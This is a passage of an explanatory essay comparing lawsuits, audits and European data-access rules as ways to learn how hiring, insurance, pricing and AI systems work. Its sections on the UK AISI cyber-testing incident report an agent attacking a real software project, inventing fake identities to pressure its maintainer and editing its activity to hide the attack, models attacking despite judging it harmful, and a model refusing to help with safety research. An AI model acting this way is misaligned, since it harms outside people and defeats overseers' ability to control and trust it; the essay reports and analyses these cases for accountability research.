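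The auditor reports the selection rate for each sex, race and ethnicity, and for the combined groups that the pymetrics audit left out, along with the ratio of each rate to the highest group's rate. The law doesn't cover age or disability, so an audit under it wouldn't have tested Derek Mobley's main claim against Workday. The law also sets no passing score, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though anyone who sued could use that ratio as evidence.

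The city's rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule human judgment. Each employer decides for itself whether its hiring meets any of these conditions. A company that says its recruiters make up their own minds can conclude that it doesn't need an audit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had students look for the audits on employers' websites. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted one. The title refers to the fact that an outsider can't tell why any of the other 373 hadn't. Some probably didn't use such tools, some probably thought the rules didn't apply to them, and some may have been breaking the law.

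The city could investigate employers, but it did so badly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city had found one possible violation among 32 companies, and the Comptroller's staff found 17 when they re-examined the same companies. The city had particular trouble with employers that disclosed nothing. Complaints couldn't solve this problem, because applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain.

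The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised to improve. In January 2026 the law firm DLA Piper told employers that they might face stricter enforcement. Better enforcement would probably lead more employers to post audits, but each audit would still consist mostly of ratios, which don't show what the software looks for in an applicant or why the employer bought it.

### A test that found what nobody was looking for

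Voluntary testing has produced much more striking results with frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gets access to them under voluntary agreements with developers, as Calcalist notes. Some of its results are reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. However, one of the four, a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released, often refused to help with the research, as did another Claude model.

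In a different exercise in July 2026, AISI asked seven models to break into a simulated computer network and find a protected piece of data. It had left internet access on and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. On July 28 its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they then found that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real, public software project. The agent had created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code.

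Across 122 runs, AISI counted 19 actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These figures are weak evidence of how often either model would misbehave in ordinary use. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found.

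AISI was partly to blame. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, it had no monitoring designed for the exercise, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that "you just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organization Apollo Research called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but he also thought AISI should have had the monitoring in place from the start.

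A lawsuit would almost certainly not have uncovered this. AISI found no resulting harm, and a maintainer who rejects suspicious code has little to sue over. He also couldn't have known that the strangers pressuring him were all one AI agent in a government test. AISI published its first report a week after the discovery.

### What the investigators could establish

It was harder to work out why Mythos 5 had done it. The agent had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had reasonably mistaken real people for simulated ones, the fault would lie mostly with the test.

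Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation at AISI:

1. They went back to the point just before the agent submitted the malicious code.
2. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relies on in long tasks and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.
3. They let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the real internet.
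4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and against the rules. Yet with all 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. With a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" added, it attacked in 3 of 25. An honest mistake about who was real can't explain this. Five of the six other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people.

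The researchers could also read the models' full private reasoning, which the public can't. In one example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. An auditor who saw only the model's actions would have known about the attack but not about this reasoning. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic worked from uncensored transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed.

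The replays are less reliable when a model detects that it is in a simulation, as newer models often do, and this problem may get worse. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it detected the simulation too often. Opus 5.5 never attacked, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected a test.

Anthropic published its own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day in October. The company has been unusually open about such failures, but it still made serious mistakes in reviewing the four incidents that METR is investigating. In July, it had described the first three as closer to operational failures because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. After replaying the transcripts and studying the models' internal activity, the company concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased toward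 that belief, and it regretted making such strong claims. Collecting material for METR's outside review also led the company to the fourth incident, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

Anthropic had every kind of access in the table above, including its training data, but couldn't find a single root cause. It also acknowledged that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehavior this serious. An auditor with complete access can still fail to think of the right test, and Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no permitted solution.

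### Proposals for regular audits of AI developers

Developers can currently decide which auditors get access and for how long. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for independent auditors to routinely verify developers' safety and security claims, with secure access to non-public information. Their four proposed levels of assurance range from a time-limited examination of particular systems to continuous checks using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

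The levels would help with the problem HireVue's announcement created, because a developer that claimed to have passed an audit would have to say at which level, and a reader could look up what that involved. The paper's many contributors include people from METR and Apollo Research, which could expect to do some of the audits. These contributors also know better than most what auditors currently can't get. But grading audits doesn't settle who pays for them, or what happens when a developer under commercial pressure wants to release a model before the auditors have finished.

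### How lawsuits affect testing

A company that tests its own algorithm creates a record that someone may later use in court. UnitedHealth has to produce its AI Review Board's reviews of nH Predict, and the states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied partly on the company's public admissions about its agents. A cautious lawyer might tell a client to test less, or might direct the tests herself so that privilege covers them, as Workday's lawyers did.

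There is some direct evidence that legal risk discourages testing. Idaho stopped checking its Medicaid budget formula during the lawsuit over it, on its lawyers' advice. Legal risk also limited the pymetrics audit, though more subtly. The company was interested in examining combinations of race and sex, but regulators didn't recognize those groups. Wilson and colleagues explain that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could have created grounds for a legal dispute, so everyone agreed to leave the subject out.

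Other evidence points the opposite way. Workday did test for bias. Pymetrics built its process around the four-fifths rule because regulators use it to look for discrimination, so the threat of legal action was one reason to test. Anthropic released the full transcript of a run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The disclosure is admirable but may not be typical, and a company already facing hundreds of plaintiffs over the same behavior might have kept quiet. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody can count the tests that companies decided not to run.

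Secrecy is probably the more visible drawback. Once lawyers direct a test, the company has reason to show the results to as few people as possible, even among the engineers who could fix the problem.

### Whether the law should protect self-audits

One remedy would be a legal shield that keeps a company's voluntary tests of its own systems out of court. Supporters argue that companies would then look harder for problems and write down what they found. Opponents answer that a shield would hide the best evidence of what a company knew, and that people who sue over algorithms already have too little evidence.

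American courts have mostly been unwilling to create such a protection themselves. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to give universities a privilege for confidential tenure reviews in a discrimination case. Congress has made a narrow exception for lenders. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can keep the results of a voluntary test for discrimination confidential, such as sending Black and white testers to ask for the same loan. The lender loses this protection if it doesn't act to correct a likely violation shown by the test, or if it uses the results to defend itself. Ordinary loan files and statistics calculated from them stay open to discovery.

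Many states passed laws in the 1990s to shield companies' environmental self-audits, but a 1998 study for the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that companies in those states audited more. Software companies might respond differently, because factories already have permits and inspectors to worry about. Still, the result weakens the main argument for a broad shield, which is that it would lead to more testing.

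A rule like the one for lenders would serve the public better than Workday's privilege, which applies whether or not Workday fixes the problems its tests uncovered. But companies would have little reason to accept a duty to fix problems while they could still get unconditional secrecy by putting a lawyer in charge of the test. The new rule would therefore help only if courts also became less willing to treat routine bias tests as legal advice.

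## How lawsuits and audits compare

If audits revealed as much as lawsuits do, the public would lose little by keeping companies' own tests out of court. The eleven lawsuits in the table, all described earlier, give some idea of what lawsuits add. The last column gives the number of months from the complaint until evidence about the algorithm first appeared in a public court document. These figures are approximate because a fact can sit in a filing for months before a judge or reporter repeats it.

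| Case | Design | Objective | Deployment | Who learned it, and how | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | Inputs and outputs, not the code | Internal documents, still private | Company's account of how staff review stays | Public: sworn declarations. Lawyers: documents | 27 |
| Cigna | List of matching codes | Savings estimates | Seconds per denial (disputed) | Public: mostly reporters, before the suit. Lawyers: 2.1 million pages | 20 |
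| RealPage | Data sources, models, price limits | Remarks by staff and landlords | Auto-accept, pricing advisers | Public: government's complaint and settlement papers | 0 |
| Yardi (*Mach*) | Whose data the code uses | Little | Agents posing as renters | Experts: source code. Public: ruling | 20 |
| Brookdale | A few task times | Avoiding overstaffing | Simulated shortfall, limits on managers | Public: class ruling, court records, reporters | 68 |
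| Workday | Steps of one feature | Little | Application totals, no hiring data | Public: sworn answers quoted in a ruling | 27 |
| Idaho | Whole formula | Predicting spending | Untested budgets, vague appeals | Lawyers: court order within weeks. Public: ruling and agreement | 50 |
| Houston | Basic calculation | Target for removing teachers | Role in dismissals | Public: ruling | 36 |
| Meta | Sources of training text | Alleged approval of pirated books | Little | Public: filings Meta had tried to seal | 18 |
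| Anthropic | Sources of training text | A permanent library | Little | Public: ruling | 10 |
| OpenAI (news) | How often it repeats articles | Little | Users' conversations | Experts: chat logs. Public: OpenAI's motion | 33 |

The median is 27 months. Private discovery contributed little to what the public knows about Cigna and RealPage, since most of it came from reporters and the Justice Department. None of the eleven cases has gone to trial, so the public has had to rely on motions, rulings and settlement papers.

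Audits have been faster than lawsuits. Researchers examined pymetrics' code and published their findings the next year, and AISI reported Mythos 5's attack a week after discovering it. But audits have revealed much less about what companies wanted their algorithms to achieve.

### How old the evidence is

The waits in the UnitedHealth and Yardi cases work out like this:

- ***Lokken v. UnitedHealth*:** from November 14, 2023, when Law360 records the filing, to February 14, 2026, is 27 months. The order to produce design documents came 23 days later, on March 9, so the wait was about 28 months.
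- ***Mach v. Yardi*:** from February 8, 2024, to September 8, 2025, is 19 months. The ruling on the source code came 28 days later, on October 6, so the wait was about 20 months.

The parties saw the evidence on other dates. UnitedHealth asked for more time because the records covered nearly a decade, and the judge moved the deadline from March 30 to April 29, as Hilton reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. The new deadline was more than 29 months after the complaint, and the company later got another short extension. The renters suing Yardi had the code before the public ruling. According to the Alameda County Superior Court's *Mach v. Yardi Systems, Inc* (2025), the two sides agreed on the first phase of discovery in October 2024 and argued about its results on July 8, 2025, so the renters' experts probably read the code between 8 and 17 months after the complaint.

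Neither court said how often UnitedHealth or Yardi revises its program. If both companies released a new version every three months, UnitedHealth would have released nine before the order and Yardi six before the ruling. With a release every two weeks, the totals would have been about 60 for UnitedHealth and 43 for Yardi.

The programs in these lawsuits have changed at very different speeds. Brookdale's task times go back about two decades, and Idaho used its budget formula for years without improving it, so old evidence about either was still useful. Workday added HiredScore's features after Derek Mobley sued. Developers replace language models within months. When AISI published its investigation of Mythos 5 in October 2026, three months after the attack, it could already compare the model with newer ones.

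Old evidence is enough to win compensation for past harm, which is what most plaintiffs want, but it is much less useful for warning people who use the current version of an algorithm. Evidence of the algorithm's objective probably stays relevant longer than its code, because a company can rewrite a program several times while still trying to shorten nursing-home stays or raise rents.

### Compulsion and consent

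The claim that lawsuits reveal more than audits depends partly on courts' power to compel disclosure. When UnitedHealth refused to hand over pay and discipline records for its care coordinators, Judge Elkins ordered it to. An auditor who was refused the same records couldn't have asked a judge to order their release.

A judge can order a company to disclose only what is relevant to the legal claims. The patients suing UnitedHealth can't get the data behind nH Predict, so their experts can't test its predictions, which is probably the first thing an auditor would want to do. A company that consents to an audit, as pymetrics and Anthropic did, can answer questions that aren't relevant to any legal claim.

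The power to compel disclosure may also reduce how much evidence exists. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce every document and message that discusses nH Predict. An employee who knows that courts can order this might phone a colleague about a flaw instead of emailing. The law firm Reed Smith, in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), advises companies to prepare for a new European disclosure rule by reviewing how they retain documents and protecting privileged legal analysis. This is ordinary advice, and a company that follows it might end up keeping more records.

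A company that discourages written warnings probably wouldn't show them to an auditor either, so auditors lose little when employees write less down. The company's engineers may lose more, because they need clear records to fix problems.

Lawsuits have the clearest advantage over audits when a company expects the evidence to hurt its interests, as with savings forecasts and staff incentives, because courts can compel disclosure. An auditor with the company's cooperation can often do more technical testing beyond the issues in a particular legal dispute.

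### Opposing experts and paid auditors

An auditor who hopes to work for other vendors has a reason to be lenient with the current one. The plaintiffs' lawyers have the opposite incentive, and in a big case they can do far more work than an audit budget would normally cover, as the lawyers for Brookdale's residents did.

But the experts litigants hire are partisan too. Brookdale's experts attacked the residents' simulation, and the judge never had to decide who was right. An independent auditor could have visited the homes and timed the showers.

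Experts hired by opposing sides are most convincing when they agree. OpenAI's expert and the experts for the Times and the Daily News group found nearly the same rate of copied news text in ChatGPT conversations. Because OpenAI benefits from a low figure and the newspapers from a high one, their agreement is better evidence than either figure alone. The agreement doesn't correct for any flaws in the sample of conversations, though.

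Opposing lawyers may also be slow to examine what a company discloses. Mobley's lawyers appeared to have waited months to download documents that Workday had given them. Even diligent lawyers look mainly for evidence that helps their clients. If an expert reading Yardi's code had found a bug that set some rents too low, the renters would have had little reason to mention it.

Plaintiffs are better than paid auditors at finding evidence of the harm they are suing over, but a fair overall assessment needs someone with no stake in the result. The terms of the pymetrics audit came fairly close to meeting that standard, although company employees co-wrote the report.

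### Oaths and company reports

A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and the other side can question her. A company's press release has neither safeguard, though regulators can punish false advertising.

An oath guarantees less than it seems to, because a witness can tell the truth and still leave out what matters. UnitedHealth's main witness, for example, never swore that doctors ignore nH Predict's reports. Lawyers usually draft such declarations and choose the words carefully.

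Depositions are better than written statements because the questioner can follow up. In Idaho, one official after another testified that somebody else understood the budget formula. The agency would not have admitted that in a written statement. But the questioner still needs documents to know what to ask, and may need a second session, as the news organizations suing OpenAI did.

Companies can also be frank in reports that aren't made under oath, as Anthropic was about Claude's attacks on outside systems. But Anthropic could choose what to publish and when, and nobody could make its engineers answer questions about what it left out.

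The larger weakness of testimony is that the public may never see it. RealPage, Brookdale, the Houston school district and Anthropic all settled before trial. The public often learned details from disputes over disclosure instead. UnitedHealth described nH Predict in detail because it was trying to avoid handing over documents. The public might have learned less if the company had quietly produced everything, even though the plaintiffs would have learned more.

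### Which algorithms end up in court

People have to notice a harm before they can sue over it. A patient who gets a letter ending her coverage knows something has happened, even if she has never heard of the nH Predict algorithm. A job applicant with a low score usually hears nothing. The least noticeable harms, such as a slightly higher price or a job advertisement someone never sees, may affect the most people.

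The harm must also fit a legal claim. Three of the patients who sued Cigna lost their claims over its PxDx system because they couldn't show that the company had used it on their bills. A badly designed program can still be legal. In Houston, the judge let the teachers challenge the secrecy of their scores but not the district's choice of an unreliable method.

Finally, the case must be worth a lawyer's time. Suppose pricing software adds $40 a month to a woman's rent for two years. She loses $960, of which a lawyer working for a third of the award would earn $320. The three experts in the Idaho case cost more than $40,000. A class action for 100,000 such renters would be worth $96 million, so lawyers have more reason to sue companies with huge numbers of customers than a small landlord or a local clinic. Lawyers and their clients also risk losing money. After Yardi won in California, the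 judgment allowed it and two landlords to seek their court costs from the renters.

Lawsuits overrepresent algorithms that someone already suspects of causing harm. Voluntary audits have nearly the opposite bias, because companies are more likely to agree to one when they expect good results. Neither can show how common harmful algorithms are. A regulator could estimate that by inspecting companies at random, if it had the power and staff to do so.

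### Arbitration and early dismissal

Many people can't bring their case to court because they have agreed to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker settles the dispute. Customers often accept an arbitration clause when they sign up for a service, as do workers when they take a job. The arbitrator decides how much each side must disclose, usually less than a court would require, and the documents and hearing normally stay private.

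Many of these contracts also contain a class waiver, a promise not to join with others in one case. The Supreme Court upheld such waivers for consumers in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) and for employees in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018). In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), it enforced a waiver against merchants who needed an economic analysis that would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, even though none of them could win more than $38,549. Someone trying to prove that an algorithm had overcharged her by $960 would be in a much worse position.

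Thousands of people sometimes file individual arbitration claims against a company at the same time. This can pressure the company, which may owe a fee for each claim, but the evidence usually stays private. Arbitration clauses don't bind government agencies that never signed them, so their lawsuits are particularly important for the public record.

People who do get to court may lose before discovery begins. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), an antitrust case, the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. The Court extended this rule to other civil cases in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). The rule is a serious obstacle for people suing over secret software.

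The two suits over Cendyn's hotel-pricing software show how much a ruling on dismissal can matter. In the Las Vegas case, *Gibson*, the appeals court upheld the dismissal, so no court examined evidence of how often hotels followed the software's recommendations. The Atlantic City plaintiffs won their appeal and may get that evidence through discovery. Early dismissal does prevent some useless searches, and a company shouldn't have to open its files to everyone who objects to its prices. But a judge can't know which searches will be useless when the company has all the evidence.

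### Discovery as regulation

Some legal scholars think courts undervalue discovery by treating it only as preparation for a trial. Congress often relies on private lawsuits to enforce laws, including those against price fixing and job discrimination. Zambrano argues that this system depends on discovery, which he sees as a deterrent much like an agency's subpoena power. A Jotwell review of his article praises him for treating discovery as "a process and an end in itself".

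Regulators often depend on manufacturers for information about product risks. In *When All Else Fails* (2007), Wendy Wagner argued that lawsuits can force out information that agencies never received. In *Introspection Through Litigation* (2015), Joanna Schwartz described hospitals and police departments that studied lawsuits against them and found mistakes that their internal reporting had missed.

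The evidence on algorithms is mixed. Idaho's depositions exposed failures that the agency hadn't understood, but ten years later the agency still hadn't replaced its formula. RealPage changed its software, mostly under pressure from the government. Other companies can learn from a public ruling, such as the one in the Yardi case, but not from documents under a protective order. Zambrano's theory may therefore apply better to deterrence than to learning, since a company can worry about its own embarrassing emails without seeing a competitor's.

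Critics object to the cost of discovery. The Supreme Court worried in *Twombly* that companies would settle even weak cases to avoid it. The rent cases offer some support for this concern. FPI Management settled the Seattle suit a week before the California judge found no evidence of price fixing in *Mach*. Discovery costs may not have been the reason, though, because the settlement also spared FPI the risk of losing.

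*A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse* (2018) argues that the debate about discovery relies on a few memorable examples because there is very little reliable evidence about what happens in discovery. Critics usually count the parties' spending and overlook the benefits to the public. Miller (2013) goes further, calling the fears about cost speculative, overstated, and convenient for defendants who want to avoid discovery and trial. Stancil (2018), in *Discovery and the Social Benefits of Private Litigation*, considers less traditional costs as well as the usual ones. With software, the less visible costs could include the weeks that engineers spend explaining an old program instead of improving the current one.

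Zambrano accepts that costs matter but objects to judges using them to justify restrictions elsewhere, such as stricter tests for complaints. If machine learning, for example, makes document searches cheaper, those restrictions may remain even though the reason for them has weakened.

The costs reported in these cases vary too much to support a general rule, from about $156,000 for UnitedHealth's main document review to nearly $3.9 million for the Brookdale residents' lawyers. A judge can reduce the cost by starting with the most useful question, as the court did in the Yardi case. That seems better than dismissing the suit before anyone has looked at the software.

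### Data-access rights in Europe

Courts in much of continental Europe can't order discovery on the American scale. People there can instead use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, to ask a company what data it holds about them. If the company makes certain important decisions about them automatically, they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". They can do both without filing a lawsuit or suspecting the company of wrongdoing.

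British drivers used this right against two ride-hailing companies, Uber and Ola, in the Netherlands. Uber had accused six drivers of fraud or other harmful activity and closed their accounts. When drivers asked for their data and an explanation of the systems that assigned trips and set prices, Uber sent a general description as a PDF. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber on April 4, 2023. According to WageIndicator's summary of the decision, *April 2023*, the drivers were entitled to enough information to understand a decision about them or challenge it. The court gave Uber a month to comply. It also ruled that a PDF wasn't the machine-readable format the law requires for some of the data, which matters to drivers who want to combine and analyze their records.

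The trade site TaxiPoint reports that Uber had to explain how it used drivers' data and profiles to set pay and prices and to allocate work. The court treated the prices as "successive decisions, each with financial consequences", so drivers didn't have to show that any single fare had harmed them much. Ola's drivers won a similar ruling on the same day over a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of trips. WageIndicator notes that human checks on automated decisions must be meaningful rather than token. A company in Cigna's position could therefore have trouble avoiding the rule by having a doctor approve each decision in a second.

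The Amsterdam court rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold information needed to explain these decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). But the drivers didn't get their explanation immediately after winning. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000, equivalent to 146 days at €4,000 a day, plus €4,000 for each further day.

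### What counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out how much a company must explain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman identified as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was good.

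An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should get her own data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different answers got the same value. He also wanted the company to list other scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether it had applied the same rule.

The CJEU took a different approach in February 2025, holding that the GDPR gives people a real right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. A complex formula isn't enough because most people couldn't understand it, and a detailed description of every step isn't enough either. It might be enough to tell CK how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. The company would also have to explain why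 her actual score differed from the information it had sent her.

This is more useful than source code to someone who wants to correct a mistake or improve her score, but less useful to an expert who wants to test the system. CK could learn that her address counted against her, but not whether the formula predicts unpaid bills accurately or whether the company knew that the formula treated some groups unfairly.

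If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access in such cases. European regulators can demand any information they need for their work, but their staff must keep confidential information secret. The public may therefore learn as little from them as from the monitor who inspects RealPage's code.

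European procedures can be very slow too. An Austrian court issued a final ruling in CK's favor on October 23, 2019. The Vienna authority responsible for enforcing it then refused to do so, even though the company had given her no further information. The CJEU ruled 64 months after the Austrian ruling, and the Vienna court still had to apply the CJEU's decision to her case.

Regulators also take years. In 2020, a French human rights group complained about Uber to CNIL, the French regulator, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The fine concerned automated systems that closed drivers' accounts without adequately informing them. Uber called it disproportionate and said it would appeal, Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating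 driver suspensions*. The company says its policies include human reviews.

Drivers are also seeking money over the pricing system. Worker Info Exchange International has sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries. In *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, Richardson (2026) reports the group's claim that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled in *O'Connor v. Uber* (2018) that drivers had to take disputes over their employment status to individual arbitration.

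The right of access may soon become narrower. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would limit the use of access requests for purposes other than data protection. A critique in Verfassungsblog (2025) pointed out that people also use such requests to prove other wrongs, as patients do when they ask for medical records. It added that a company can't know someone's true motive and that anyone could claim a permitted one. EU governments and the European Parliament were still considering the changes in July 2026, according to the campaign group EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

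### A European rule on disclosure

The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closer to American discovery. It treats software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets out how disclosure will work. Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself:

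1. His parents sue the developer and present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, such as his conversations and medical records.
2. They ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, for example its safety tests.
3. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also make the developer present technical evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
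4. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The developer can try to prove otherwise.

The parents would still have to prove the harm and that the defect caused it, though the court can presume causation if the harm is typical of that kind of defect. If the technology makes the case excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, causation or both, provided the parents show that what it presumes is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions too. The directive therefore deals with a problem Mobley faces in the Workday case, where missing evidence hurts the person who couldn't get it.

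Mobley could not have used these rules, however. They cover only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. A lost job, higher rent or lower pay doesn't qualify. Families suing over chatbots claim harms that the directive covers, but most of the other plaintiffs in the table don't.

The directive could also require American companies to disclose documents they keep private. Reed Smith warns that in-house lawyers' communications aren't privileged in many EU countries. A developer whose in-house lawyers directed its safety tests, as Workday's did with its bias tests, might therefore have to disclose those tests in Europe.

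EU countries must write the directive into their own laws by December 9, 2026, and many looked likely to be late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished, twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken early steps and five with no publicly known progress. Some are writing new disclosure rules, while others are relying at least partly on existing procedures. Judges with little experience of ordering companies to disclose internal documents will have to decide how much disclosure is proportionate.
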